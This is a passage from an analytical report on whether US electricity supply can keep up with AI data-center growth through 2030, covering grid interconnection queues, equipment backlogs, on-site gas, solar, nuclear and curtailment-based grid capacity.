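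Recent reforms have started to help. Most operators now study projects in groups, so one withdrawal does less damage, and they require larger deposits and proof that the developer controls the land. PJM closed its queue to new requests in 2022 while it worked through the backlog. Its active queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). PJM has replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", which tests each project's finances and site, according to pv magazine's *More than 67 GW storage, 14 GW solar seek interconnection* (2026). Nationally, developers withdrew 733 GW of projects in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026, though 1,919 GW was still waiting at the end of June. That is more than the combined capacity of all American power plants, but most of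 it will probably never be built.

Data centers go through a similar but separate process. CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. Engineers have to check that the grid can deliver the power and that it will stay stable if the data center suddenly disconnects. In 2024, 60 data centers in Virginia switched to backup power at once after a minor disturbance, and Hertz-Shargel and Seiple say the switch nearly caused a wider failure.

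Even a quick study helps little if the transmission lines haven't been built. American companies built more than 1,300 miles of high-voltage lines a year in the 2010s but have built only 560 a year since 2020. PJM has approved an $11.8 billion transmission expansion, and Texas plans to spend $33 billion on its own. Such projects generally take 5 to 10 years, although Texas hopes to finish by 2030 or 2031.

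Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it. PJM's record supports only part of that argument. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) says that more than 55 GW of generation has cleared PJM's queue but still needs transmission and contracts with data centers. Thomas leads a trade group of power producers, who would profit from those contracts. Still, his figure suggests that clearing the queue isn't enough to get a plant built if nobody has promised to buy its power.

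### PJM's shortfall

In Hertz-Shargel and Seiple's comparison for April 2026, utilities in PJM's region had committed to serve 78 GW of new large loads, while the new plants in PJM's pipeline had 36 GW of accredited capacity (capacity after PJM's discounts). The 42 GW difference doesn't mean that PJM will be short by that amount in any particular year.

The 78 GW includes every kind of large load, although a Wood Mackenzie press release describes it all as data centers. The commitments also stretch over many years, and some of the customers will never connect. PJM expects data centers to add up to about 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030. The 36 GW on the supply side predates PJM's first reformed study round. In August, PJM's *Over 700 new generation projects accepted into first cycle* (2026) announced that projects with more than 200 GW of combined rated capacity had qualified for that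 round. Gas makes up nearly half, according to Inside Climate News' *Natural Gas Dominates PJM's First Reformed Grid Queue, Driven by Data-Center Demand*, which adds that most projects entering PJM's queue have never been built.

The 36 GW could cover PJM's forecast of data-center growth if developers finished all of it by 2030, few old plants closed, and other demand grew little. The timing makes this unlikely. S&P Global found that most of the new gas capacity on PJM's fast track will not run before 2029, and that most additions until then will come from upgrades to existing plants.

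A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator projected that, in its worst case for 2030, PJM would have to cut off some customers on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). That is over 100 times PJM's planning limit of about one day in ten years. PJM probably won't let that happen, because it can refuse or limit new customers first. In August 2026, it asked federal regulators to let it connect data centers that bring no new supply, on condition that it can cut their power before anyone else's (Patel, 2026, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*).

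### Texas prices and the 2026 pause

Texas relies on market prices to attract investment in power plants. Wholesale electricity there has sold for $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh), while Hertz-Shargel and Seiple estimate that a new gas plant needs $78 to $100. The state can run short of power even when average prices are low, because the average mostly reflects ordinary hours. Peak solar output in Texas rose from 4 GW in late 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, which makes midday power very cheap. But the state's grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts that it won't have enough power for peak demand in summer 2028. Gas plants could earn more when power is scarce, but regulators cap the price, and investors can't be sure how many such hours there will be.

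AI developers could easily afford the higher price of 7.8 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to what Epoch AI's cost model already assumes. But a higher market price would raise bills for everyone. PJM plans to avoid this by splitting its market. New large loads that want firm service must sign multi-year contracts with new suppliers, while existing plants sell at a lower price. Texas has no such arrangement but offers cheap loans for new plants, which Hertz-Shargel and Seiple judge insufficient.

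Requests to connect to the grid in Texas have grown far beyond what the state could serve. Data centers were seeking 143.5 GW in October 2025. By August 2026 the queue for large users held more than 1,800 projects totaling 474 GW, and about 90% of the projects were data centers. The highest demand Texas has recorded is a little over 90 GW.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid. The same day, ERCOT, the state's grid operator, stopped Batch Zero, its first group study of large electricity users (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT also stopped approving power for new data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers.

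Only the permit freeze has clearly ended. The agency resumed work by November 16 and has since approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted its pause on grid connections. ERCOT must report on the audit by December 10, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss the results on December 17. The outcome may not last, because Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers write stricter rules.

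ERCOT's early sorting suggests how much of the queue is serious. In September it conditionally put 204 projects with 66.4 GW in the top tier of Batch Zero and another 127.9 GW in a second tier. It excluded 302.2 GW, about 60% of the capacity it sorted. Even the top tier would add demand equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record, so removing speculative projects would reduce the problem but not solve it.

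### Transformers and other equipment

Power plants need transformers to raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines, and data centers need them to lower it again. Few factories make the largest transformers, which are usually built to order from specialized steel. In August 2025, Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply of large power transformers would fall about 30% short of demand that year, with an average wait of about 128 weeks. That is about two and a half years, longer than developers need to build a data center.

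A company that waits for approval before ordering its transformers can therefore finish the building with no way to power it. Rich companies can order early and reuse the equipment elsewhere if a project fails, but smaller ones can't take that risk as easily. New rules can add to the wait. After the Virginia incident, ERCOT began drafting requirements that would stop data centers from switching to backup power too quickly. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple warn that projects late in development may need new backup systems or a redesign to comply. Gas turbines are also scarce, and CSIS reported orders extending past 2028.

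### Local consent and electricity bills

On November 3, 2026, voters decided against data-center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes don't measure national opinion, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organized against a project. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, a much smaller majority than the ballot results suggest. Opposition is also spreading to state governments. By May 2026, politicians had proposed at least 18 state bills and 86 local moratoriums, according to a Bloom Energy count reported in ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. Bloom Energy sells on-site power equipment, so it benefits when developers worry about the grid.

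Developers can respond to a local ban by moving, and CSIS found that 29 states were on course to more than double their data-center capacity. A statewide pause is harder to avoid, particularly in Texas, which together with Virginia was due to host about a third of national capacity in 2030.

Electricity bills are a large part of the dispute. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated in *Nature Energy* that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by about 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would raise the bill by 6% to 10% if fully passed on. Across four grids, Feng and You found that data center growth caused $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs in 2025, of which the data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%. Other customers covered the remaining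 $5.13 billion, and Arshad reports that lower-income and rural households were affected most.

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, however, found no clear relationship yet between data center growth and electricity prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Both findings can be true if the effects are large near clusters of data centers and small elsewhere. A data center can lower other customers' bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share of the grid's fixed costs.

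In PJM, data centers have added to costs, but they don't explain most of the recent increase. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026) reports that the region's wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 it covers. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 9% of that total, or about $5.1 billion, to data centers. Total costs rose by about $18 billion, so data centers would account for less than a third of the increase even if their whole contribution were new. Slow interconnection has also cost customers money. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in 2025 to reserve power plants for future peaks, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress reports that the bill would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects waiting to connect to the grid had been connected.

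States are trying to make data centers cover more of their own costs. Virginia has a tariff that charges large users for 85% of their transmission capacity while their demand is still growing to fill it, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. This protects other customers if a data center uses less power than it requested. In November 2026, Texas regulators proposed a standard contract that would make data centers pay the full cost of their connection and a minimum bill based on the power they reserve.

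Some governments go further and require data centers to bring their own power. Delaware adopted such a rule in August 2026, and Abbott had said he would work with Texas lawmakers to encourage this. Under PJM's version, a supplier can contract for new capacity elsewhere on PJM's grid, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. These rules can keep the cost of new plants off household bills, but they push more developers to compete for the same turbines and transformers.

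## Which new power sources can be ready in time?

Gas generators built at data centers are the only new source likely to supply tens of gigawatts to American AI by 2028. Solar panels with batteries could replace most of the gas, but they cost more, take up a lot of land and still need backup. Restarted nuclear plants should add about 2 GW by 2030. New reactors, enhanced geothermal plants and fusion will probably contribute little before then.

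In the table, the costs of on-site gas and solar are estimates for a data center that draws a steady 1 GW. They are based on a gas price of $4 per million BTU (British thermal units, a measure of heat) and a yearly charge of 10% of the construction cost, about the yearly payment on a 20-year loan at 8% interest, and they exclude maintenance. The totals for on-site gas count IT power, while the other totals count the plants' output.

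| Source | Time to first power | Cost per MWh | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas plants on the grid | 4–6 years | $78–100 | under 20 GW in 2026–27 | 55–65 GW, for all users | turbine backlog |
| On-site gas | weeks if rented, otherwise 1–3 years | about $80, or $93 with fuel cells | 12–40 GW | about 46 GW if all current orders are built | permits, pipelines, equipment |
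| Solar with batteries and gas backup | 1–2 years for ordinary solar farms, unproven at 1 GW | about $125 | at most 8 GW | at most 16 GW | land, labor, capital |
| Contracts with running reactors | at once to several years | mostly undisclosed | almost no new power | some upgrades | takes power from other users |
| Reactor restarts | 3–4 years | about $110 | 1.6 GW | 2.3 GW | repairs, few suitable plants |
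| Small modular reactors | 2030s | unproven | none | little or none | licensing and construction |
| Enhanced geothermal | several years | few disclosed prices | about 0.5 GW planned | no firm total | drilling at scale |
| Fusion | 2030s at best | unknown | none likely | none likely | no working power plant |

### How much on-site gas is coming

The industry calls on-site generators behind-the-meter power because they sit on the data center's side of the electricity meter. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks orders for them. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expected on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American IT capacity by the end of 2026. They also counted 75 GW of firm generator orders for AI, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its data to companies in this market,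 and outsiders can't easily check the count.

An on-site plant has to supply a data center's full facility power and keep some generators in reserve. OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 GW of gas engines. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would run about 46 GW of computers.

Many new power sources will arrive late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, quoted by Arshad, expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to take longer than the one to two years that developers plan for. Holbrook and her colleagues expect on-site capacity to at least double each year for several years, which would bring it to 12 GW or more by the end of 2028. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) raised the possibility of more than 40 GW by 2028, which would require capacity to grow 3.7-fold a year.

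### Large turbines and their backlog

The most efficient gas plants use the hot exhaust of one turbine to make steam for another. These combined-cycle plants turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but they are slow to build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a new gas plant on the grid takes at least four years, because the wait for a turbine has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. They expect less than 10 GW a year of new gas capacity in 2026 and 2027.

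GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers of large turbines, had 122 GW of gas equipment under contract after the third quarter of 2026, including both reservations and firm orders, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova* (2026). That is about four years of production at 30 GW a year, a rate the company plans to reach by 2030. In December its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said it was selling delivery slots for 2030 to 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). Nearly 8 GW of its orders are for one SoftBank project in Ohio, and those shipments won't grow much until 2028 and 2029. Siemens Energy had a record backlog of €164 billion in September, though that includes grid equipment and other products, according to dpa-AFX's *Siemens Energy will nach Rekordjahr Tempo hoch halten* (2026).

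Gas turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier busts. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, shortly before orders collapsed, and both GE and Siemens shipped less than 10 GW in some years between 2017 and 2022 (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*). To expand, manufacturers also need more turbine blades, which have to survive extreme heat. Four companies make most of the West's supply, and the blades contain yttrium, a metal whose export China controls.

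Some of today's orders come from speculators who have no data center to power. Holbrook and her colleagues found one buyer who paid 16% above the fixed price for someone else's place in line, or 46% above it with all costs included. If AI demand weakened, speculators would probably cancel first, and the backlog could shrink quickly.

### Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells

Most on-site plants use smaller machines that arrive sooner and need less construction. Some turbines are adapted jet engines, and others are simpler industrial designs. Piston engines work like car engines but can be more than 14 meters long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The table gives December 2025 estimates by Pandey and colleagues.

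| Equipment | One unit | Installed cost per kW | Wait for equipment | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-derived turbines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | weeks for small units |
| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months for larger units |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | not given | weeks |

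By September 2026, turbine makers had no open slots until after 2030, so AI companies were ordering more engines. Engine makers have found it easier to expand than turbine makers have, partly because engines run cooler and need fewer exotic metals. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and the Austrian manufacturer INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

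Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a complete on-site plant at about $5 billion for a data center with 1 GW of IT power, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt of facility power if the site has 1.4 GW of facility power. A yearly charge of 10% of the construction cost comes to $41 per MWh if the data center runs at full capacity. Small turbines use roughly 9,750 BTU per kilowatt-hour, so gas at $4 per million BTU adds $39, for a total of $80 per MWh. A data center that averages 70% of its capacity would pay about $98 per MWh, because it spreads the same construction cost over less electricity.

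Fuel cells cost more to buy than small turbines but use about a third less gas. By the same method, the higher equipment cost adds $26 per MWh and the fuel savings subtract $13, which gives $93 per MWh. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, said it could make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. That would allow about 4 GW of new fuel cells by the end of 2028 and 8 GW by the end of 2030, unless the company expands again.

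Anthropic apparently shortened its wait for generators by taking over another company's orders. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had paid about $3.4 billion for commitments to 1.7 GW of gas generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier. Reuters wrote in *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* that it could not verify the report and that neither company responded. OnePWR had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed more financing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. That article and TechRadar's *Anthropic is betting billions on natural gas generators* call the machines turbines, while Reuters calls them only heavy-duty generators. Caterpillar makes both turbines and engines, so the type is uncertain.

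The price is $2,000 per kilowatt, the top of the usual range, and includes engineering and construction capabilities. That seems cheap for a company in a hurry. At the Shackelford ratio, 1.7 GW of generators could run about 1 GW of computers. Holbrook and her colleagues estimate that an AI developer can earn $100 billion a year from a gigawatt, enough to pay for a $5 billion power plant in under three weeks. Nine months earlier, SemiAnalysis estimated that an AI cloud company earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt in rent. Even at that rate, the plant would cost about half a year's revenue.

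### Spare generators and sudden swings in load

A data center without a grid connection needs spare generators, because machines break down and need servicing. Pandey and his colleagues describe a 200 MW site with 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 of them run at about 80% of full power. If one fails, the other 22 can produce a little more, and three are still available for maintenance or as a reserve. The site's engines total 286 MW, 43% more than its 200 MW demand.

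A site's power supply is much more reliable with many small generators than with a few large ones. Suppose each generator works 95% of the time and failures are independent. The site needs 19 of its 26 engines, so it runs short of power only when at least eight are down at once, which would happen about 0.003% of the time, or 14 minutes a year. Three 100 MW turbines would provide even more spare capacity, but two of them would be down together about 0.7% of the time, or 64 hours a year. The American grid averages about six hours of outages a year. Failures aren't fully independent, though, because one broken gas pipeline can stop every generator on the site. To guard against this, some developers pay for a second gas connection or store fuel.

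AI training also makes a data center's power use rise and fall within milliseconds, as SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale* explains. Many thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange data. A generator can't change its fuel supply that fast, so a jump in load slows its spinning shaft and lowers the frequency of the current. The public grid spreads the jump across thousands of generators, but a site that runs on its own generators has far fewer to absorb it. If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment can shut the site down.

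xAI had this problem at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Its power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which twisted the turbine shafts back and forth and wore them out faster. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings. Other developers do the same, and at sites served by Liberty Energy, battery power averages half of the gas capacity. The batteries also help with pollution, because many modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half power.

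### Permits, noise and air pollution

xAI built Colossus 1 in four months by renting turbines and engines small enough to arrive on trucks. For Colossus 2, it put the data center in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, without an air permit. In March 2026 its permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

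Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed in January 2026 that the federal exemption for portable engines that stay less than a year doesn't cover turbines of this size. Mississippi relied on a state rule instead. The Southern Environmental Law Center is also challenging emissions permits at an xAI site in Mississippi. Tom's Hardware reports that the company recently installed eight converted jet turbines there, with up to 400 MW of capacity.

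The main pollutants in these permits are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of either a year usually needs a full federal review, which can take a year or more. Holbrook and her colleagues calculate that 250 MW of generators with good pollution controls would emit about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides a year if they ran nonstop. At the same rate, a 1.2 GW plant would emit about 1,160 tons. The threshold is much lower in places that already have bad air, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

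Some developers try to stay under the threshold by promising to run their generators less. Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that Oracle plans to run for OpenAI, first applied for two separate turbine plants, one with a cap of 248.9 tons. The state said it couldn't enforce limits that close to 250. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the plan in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which should cut nitrogen oxides by about 92%. But in August the state's supreme court halted the permit process, and a pipeline due that month still had no approved route. Holbrook and her colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027.

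The evidence on noise is weaker. TechRadar compares the sound of some large on-site plants to that of an international airport and blames their low hum for unexplained illnesses among neighbors, but it gives no measurements or medical study. Neighbors still have reason to oppose a plant for its noise alone, especially if it runs all night.

### Solar with batteries for a 1 GW data center

A data center that draws 1 GW around the clock uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. In a sunny place such as West Texas, solar panels that follow the sun produce about 25% of their rated output on average. Five gigawatts of panels would therefore make 30 GWh on an average day. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a range of 4 to 7 GW of panels per gigawatt of steady demand.

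The example assumes that the panels can run the site directly for 10 hours on a bright day, so batteries must cover the other 14. Batteries return about 90% of the energy put into them, so they need 15.6 GWh of charging. The example uses 16 GWh of batteries. It treats every day as one of three types, with output chosen to match the yearly average, and ignores energy carried over from one day to the next.

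| Type of day | Share of days | Solar output | Gas power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 70% | 36.4 GWh | none |
| Cloudy or midwinter | 20% | 18 GWh | about 7 GWh |
| Very dark | 10% | 9 GWh | about 15 GWh |

Gas would supply about 12% of the year's electricity, but the site would need a full gigawatt of gas generators because the batteries would be empty after a dark day. The example includes no spare generators, on the assumption that the batteries can cover short breakdowns.

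Assume also that installed panels cost $1,100 per kilowatt, batteries $200 per kilowatt-hour and gas generators $1,850 per kilowatt. The panels would cost $5.5 billion, the batteries $3.2 billion and the generators $1.9 billion, or about $10.6 billion in total. With gas at $4, the electricity would cost about $125 per MWh, compared with $80 from gas alone. Each year, adding the panels and batteries would cost nearly $400 million more and avoid about 4 million tons of carbon dioxide, or roughly $100 per ton avoided.

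Land and labor are harder to find than money. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that a site like this needs 20,000 acres (31 square miles) and 30,000 workers. Panels that don't follow the sun can sit closer together and might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, but the developer would have to buy more panels. National supply is also limited. Eliahou Ontiveros and his colleagues expect the United States to add somewhat more than 20 GW of solar a year. If 20 GW of that went to AI, it could power about four such data centers a year, or a total of 8 GW over 2027 and 2028.

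The best working example, a data center in Sparks, Nevada, is far smaller. The developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials run it on 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, equivalent to about 70 hours of outages a year.

A gigawatt version without a grid connection would also have trouble detecting short circuits. Breakers detect a short circuit by the large surge of current it causes. Spinning generators can supply five to ten times their normal current, while the electronics of solar panels and batteries can supply no more than about twice theirs. Engineers can add synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that provide the missing surge, but these would raise the cost above $125.

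### Nuclear power

Contracts with running reactors give data centers steady, carbon-free power, but they add little or no supply. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1.92 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, with deliveries growing until 2032. Meta's contract for about 1.1 GW from the Clinton plant in Illinois begins in June 2027. These contracts can keep an old plant open or pay for upgrades. If they do neither, another power plant has to replace the electricity that other customers lose. Texas regulators now review many direct deals with existing plants, nuclear or otherwise. The grid operator says the two deals approved by May 2026 let it reclaim the plant's full output within 30 minutes.

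Restarting closed reactors adds supply, but only three American plants have serious restart plans: Palisades in Michigan, with about 800 MW; Crane in Pennsylvania, with 835 MW for Microsoft; and Duane Arnold in Iowa, with 615 MW, mostly for Google. Palisades regained its operating license status in August 2025 but missed its target of producing power by year-end, and TechRadar still listed it among plants to be recommissioned in November 2026. Crane's owner moved its target from 2028 to 2027, and Duane Arnold's owner aims for early 2029. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft will pay $110 to $115 per MWh for Crane's power. TechRadar reports $4.4 billion in federal grants for the three plants, although the government's early support for Palisades and Crane came as loans.

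Small modular reactors would generate up to about 300 MW each and be built largely from factory-made parts, which their developers hope will make construction faster and cheaper. None yet supplies an American data center. TechRadar reports that the government recently approved plans for one in Tennessee, and that Amazon wants 960 MW from 12 reactors that may not run until the mid-2030s. The article places Amazon's reactors in Iowa, but the numbers match a project Amazon announced in Washington State. It also says the project will probably cost more than $1 billion, though the total is likely to be much higher. The last two large reactors built in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and started in 2023 and 2024, seven years late. At that cost per megawatt, construction alone would add about $195 per MWh. Small reactors may turn out cheaper, but a data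 center developer that needs power by 2030 can't count on them.

### Geothermal and fusion

Ordinary geothermal plants need natural underground reservoirs of hot water. Enhanced geothermal plants make their own by drilling into hot rock, cracking it and pumping water through, so they could work in many more places. Fervo Energy has sold Google power from a 3.5 MW pilot plant in Nevada since 2023. Its Utah project was due to begin with 100 MW in 2026 and reach 500 MW by 2028. Even if Fervo meets that schedule, 500 MW is less than the biggest data centers already use. In December 2025, Pandey and his colleagues expected geothermal and nuclear power to add little new generation for about three years.

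Fusion companies have signed customers but have no working power plants. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW starting in 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a 400 MW plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Both would have to solve physics and engineering problems that nobody has solved in a power plant, so their dates are much less reliable than those of a gas plant or even a reactor restart.

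### The choice between gas and solar

The main argument for gas is speed. By the cost figures given earlier, an idle data center with 1 GW of facility power loses about $16 million a day. If solar and batteries took a month longer to build than gas, the delay would cost more than the $400 million that gas saves in a year. Supporters of solar can answer that panels and batteries are easier to get than turbines, but that argument is weaker for a site without a grid connection, where solar needs nearly as many gas generators for backup as a gas-powered site would use. Without that backup, the 1 GW data center would lose 12% of its electricity, far more than the outages of about 1% of the time that some AI companies now tolerate.

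Gas looks less attractive if fuel prices rise. In the example, solar with batteries becomes cheaper when gas costs more than about $9.30 per million BTU. TechRadar reports, without naming the analysts or the markets, that analysts expect prices in some markets to more than triple by 2030. A tripling from $4 would make solar the cheaper choice. TechRadar also reports a projection that American data centers could use more gas than Germany and Japan combined by 2035, and demand on that scale would push prices up. Holbrook and her colleagues are less worried about supply, since American oil wells produce a lot of gas as a by-product, but they find that pipelines can be a serious obstacle.

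Federal policy has shifted the comparison toward gas. In the example, a 30% tax credit for panels and batteries would lower the break-even gas price, above which solar is cheaper than gas, from $9.30 to $5.80. A tax law President Trump signed in July 2025 ended the credit for solar farms that begin construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Batteries kept their credit, with limits on Chinese parts. If only the batteries qualify, the break-even price is about $8. The same law gave fuel cells a 30% credit even when they run on natural gas, which lowers their estimated cost from $93 to $76 per MWh, slightly below that of turbines.

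The EPA's January 2026 rule requires new large gas turbines that run continuously to meet a strict limit on nitrogen oxides, which in practice means installing catalysts. But catalysts don't remove carbon dioxide. A 1 GW data center running on small turbines would emit about 4.5 million tons of it a year, plus any methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

A developer can start with gas and add solar later to save fuel, which avoids most of the delay and the cost of batteries. One gigawatt of panels would supply up to a quarter of the site's electricity at about $50 per MWh. The gas it replaces costs $39 per MWh when gas is $4 per million Btu, so solar would save money only if gas rose above about $5.15. With the old tax credit, solar would have cost about $35 per MWh and saved money even with gas at $4.

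## Can developers get by with the existing grid, many sites or orbit?

The existing American grid could in principle power about 76 GW of new data centers if those data centers used less power during the busiest hours of the year, but crowded local lines will make the practical amount lower. Regulators have only begun to write rules for this arrangement. Developers could also train one model across many smaller sites. This would add little to the cost but require much more engineering, so they will probably build bigger single sites first. Data centers in orbit don't need the grid, but they will probably supply very little computing by 2030.

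### Room outside the peak hours

Utilities size the grid for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning they expect, so many plants and lines sit partly idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, Duke University, 2025) measured this in 22 regions that serve 95% of the country's peak demand. Average demand in these regions was only 53% of the peak. The study then estimated how much new demand each region could take if the new users cut back whenever the total would otherwise set a record.

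They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and treated each region's highest summer and winter demand in those years as its limits. They added a constant new load to every hour and counted any energy above the limit as curtailment, which the new users would have to do without or get elsewhere. They then found the load at which curtailment averaged 0.25% of the energy the new users could have drawn in a year. Across all the regions, this load totaled 76 GW.

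Suppose a region has a record demand of 100 GW and adds 10 GW of data centers, about the same proportion as in the study. The data centers can run at full power whenever other customers use 90 GW or less. When the others use 94 GW, the data centers must cut their use by 4 GW, or 40%. They must stop completely only if the others use the full 100 GW.

| Share of energy curtailed | New load that fits | Equivalent in full shutdown | Hours with any cut | Average length of a cut |
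|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 hours a year | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 hours a year | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 hours a year | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 438 hours a year | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

At 0.25%, the curtailed energy equals 22 hours of full shutdown, but the study spreads it over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load. In 73 of those hours, at least half of the new load could keep running. The cuts grow quickly as more data centers connect. If the newest data centers took all the additional cuts, the last 89 GW in the table would lose about 11% of their energy.

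The 76 GW would cover most of the growth in Ostrovsky's forecast of 100 GW of American AI by 2030, but much of that capacity isn't where developers want to build. PJM could take 13.3 GW at 0.25% curtailment, less than half of the data-center growth it expects by 2030. Texas could take 6.5 GW, a tenth of what projects in the top tier of its queue have requested.

### How a data center could cover the cuts

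Batteries are one way to keep the computers running. At $200 per kilowatt-hour, the price in the earlier solar example, enough batteries to fully power a 1 GW site for four hours would cost about $800 million, less than 3% of the site's cost. An average cut would use about a tenth of that energy.

Many data centers also have backup generators. The US government estimates that more than 35 GW of backup generation sits unused nationwide, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. But many of these generators burn diesel, and pollution rules limit how long they can run.

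Operators can also do less computing. They can pause a training run, lower the speed and voltage of the chips, or send work to a site in another region. In Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast, Google already postpones non-urgent computing when the grid is under stress. But chatbot users won't wait two hours for an answer, and Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that serving users takes 60% of a model's yearly energy and training takes 30%.

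Waiting for a grid connection costs far more than leaving chips idle during curtailment. By the cost figures given earlier, curtailment of 0.25%, or 22 hours of full shutdown a year, would cost the owner of a 1 GW site about $15 million annually. Opening one month sooner would gain as much computing time as 33 years of that curtailment would take away. Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than the lost hours, because data center operators often promise customers near-constant service and pay penalties when they fall short.

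### What the Duke estimate leaves out

The study compares total supply with total demand in each region and doesn't model the power lines between them. A data center could stay within the regional limit but overload the local substation, and would then still have to wait for an upgrade. S&P Global likewise finds plenty of spare generation through most of the year but expects growth to be limited by how hard it is to deliver the power.

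Cuts could also last much longer than 1.7 hours. That figure is an average over nine years and 22 regions, and lenders will care more about the worst year than the average one. A long heat wave or winter storm could bring cuts several days in a row. A battery can recharge overnight after a hot afternoon, but it may not have time to recharge between a freezing evening and the next morning.

The researchers applied the summer limit to April, May, September and October, which looks too generous because many plants close for maintenance in those months. In October 2026, unusually warm weather hit PJM's region during such closures. PJM issued an alert, and the Department of Energy ordered certain power plants to run from October 13 to 16. The order also let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort. A flexible data center might well have faced cuts that week, even with demand below the summer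 record.

Some of the spare capacity may disappear before data centers can use it. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple expect more than 94 GW of coal plants to retire over the next decade. But the 76 GW estimate by Norris and his colleagues is too low in one respect, because it leaves out the reserve plants that utilities keep beyond their record demand. They present the figure as a first approximation and say the country will still need new plants and lines.

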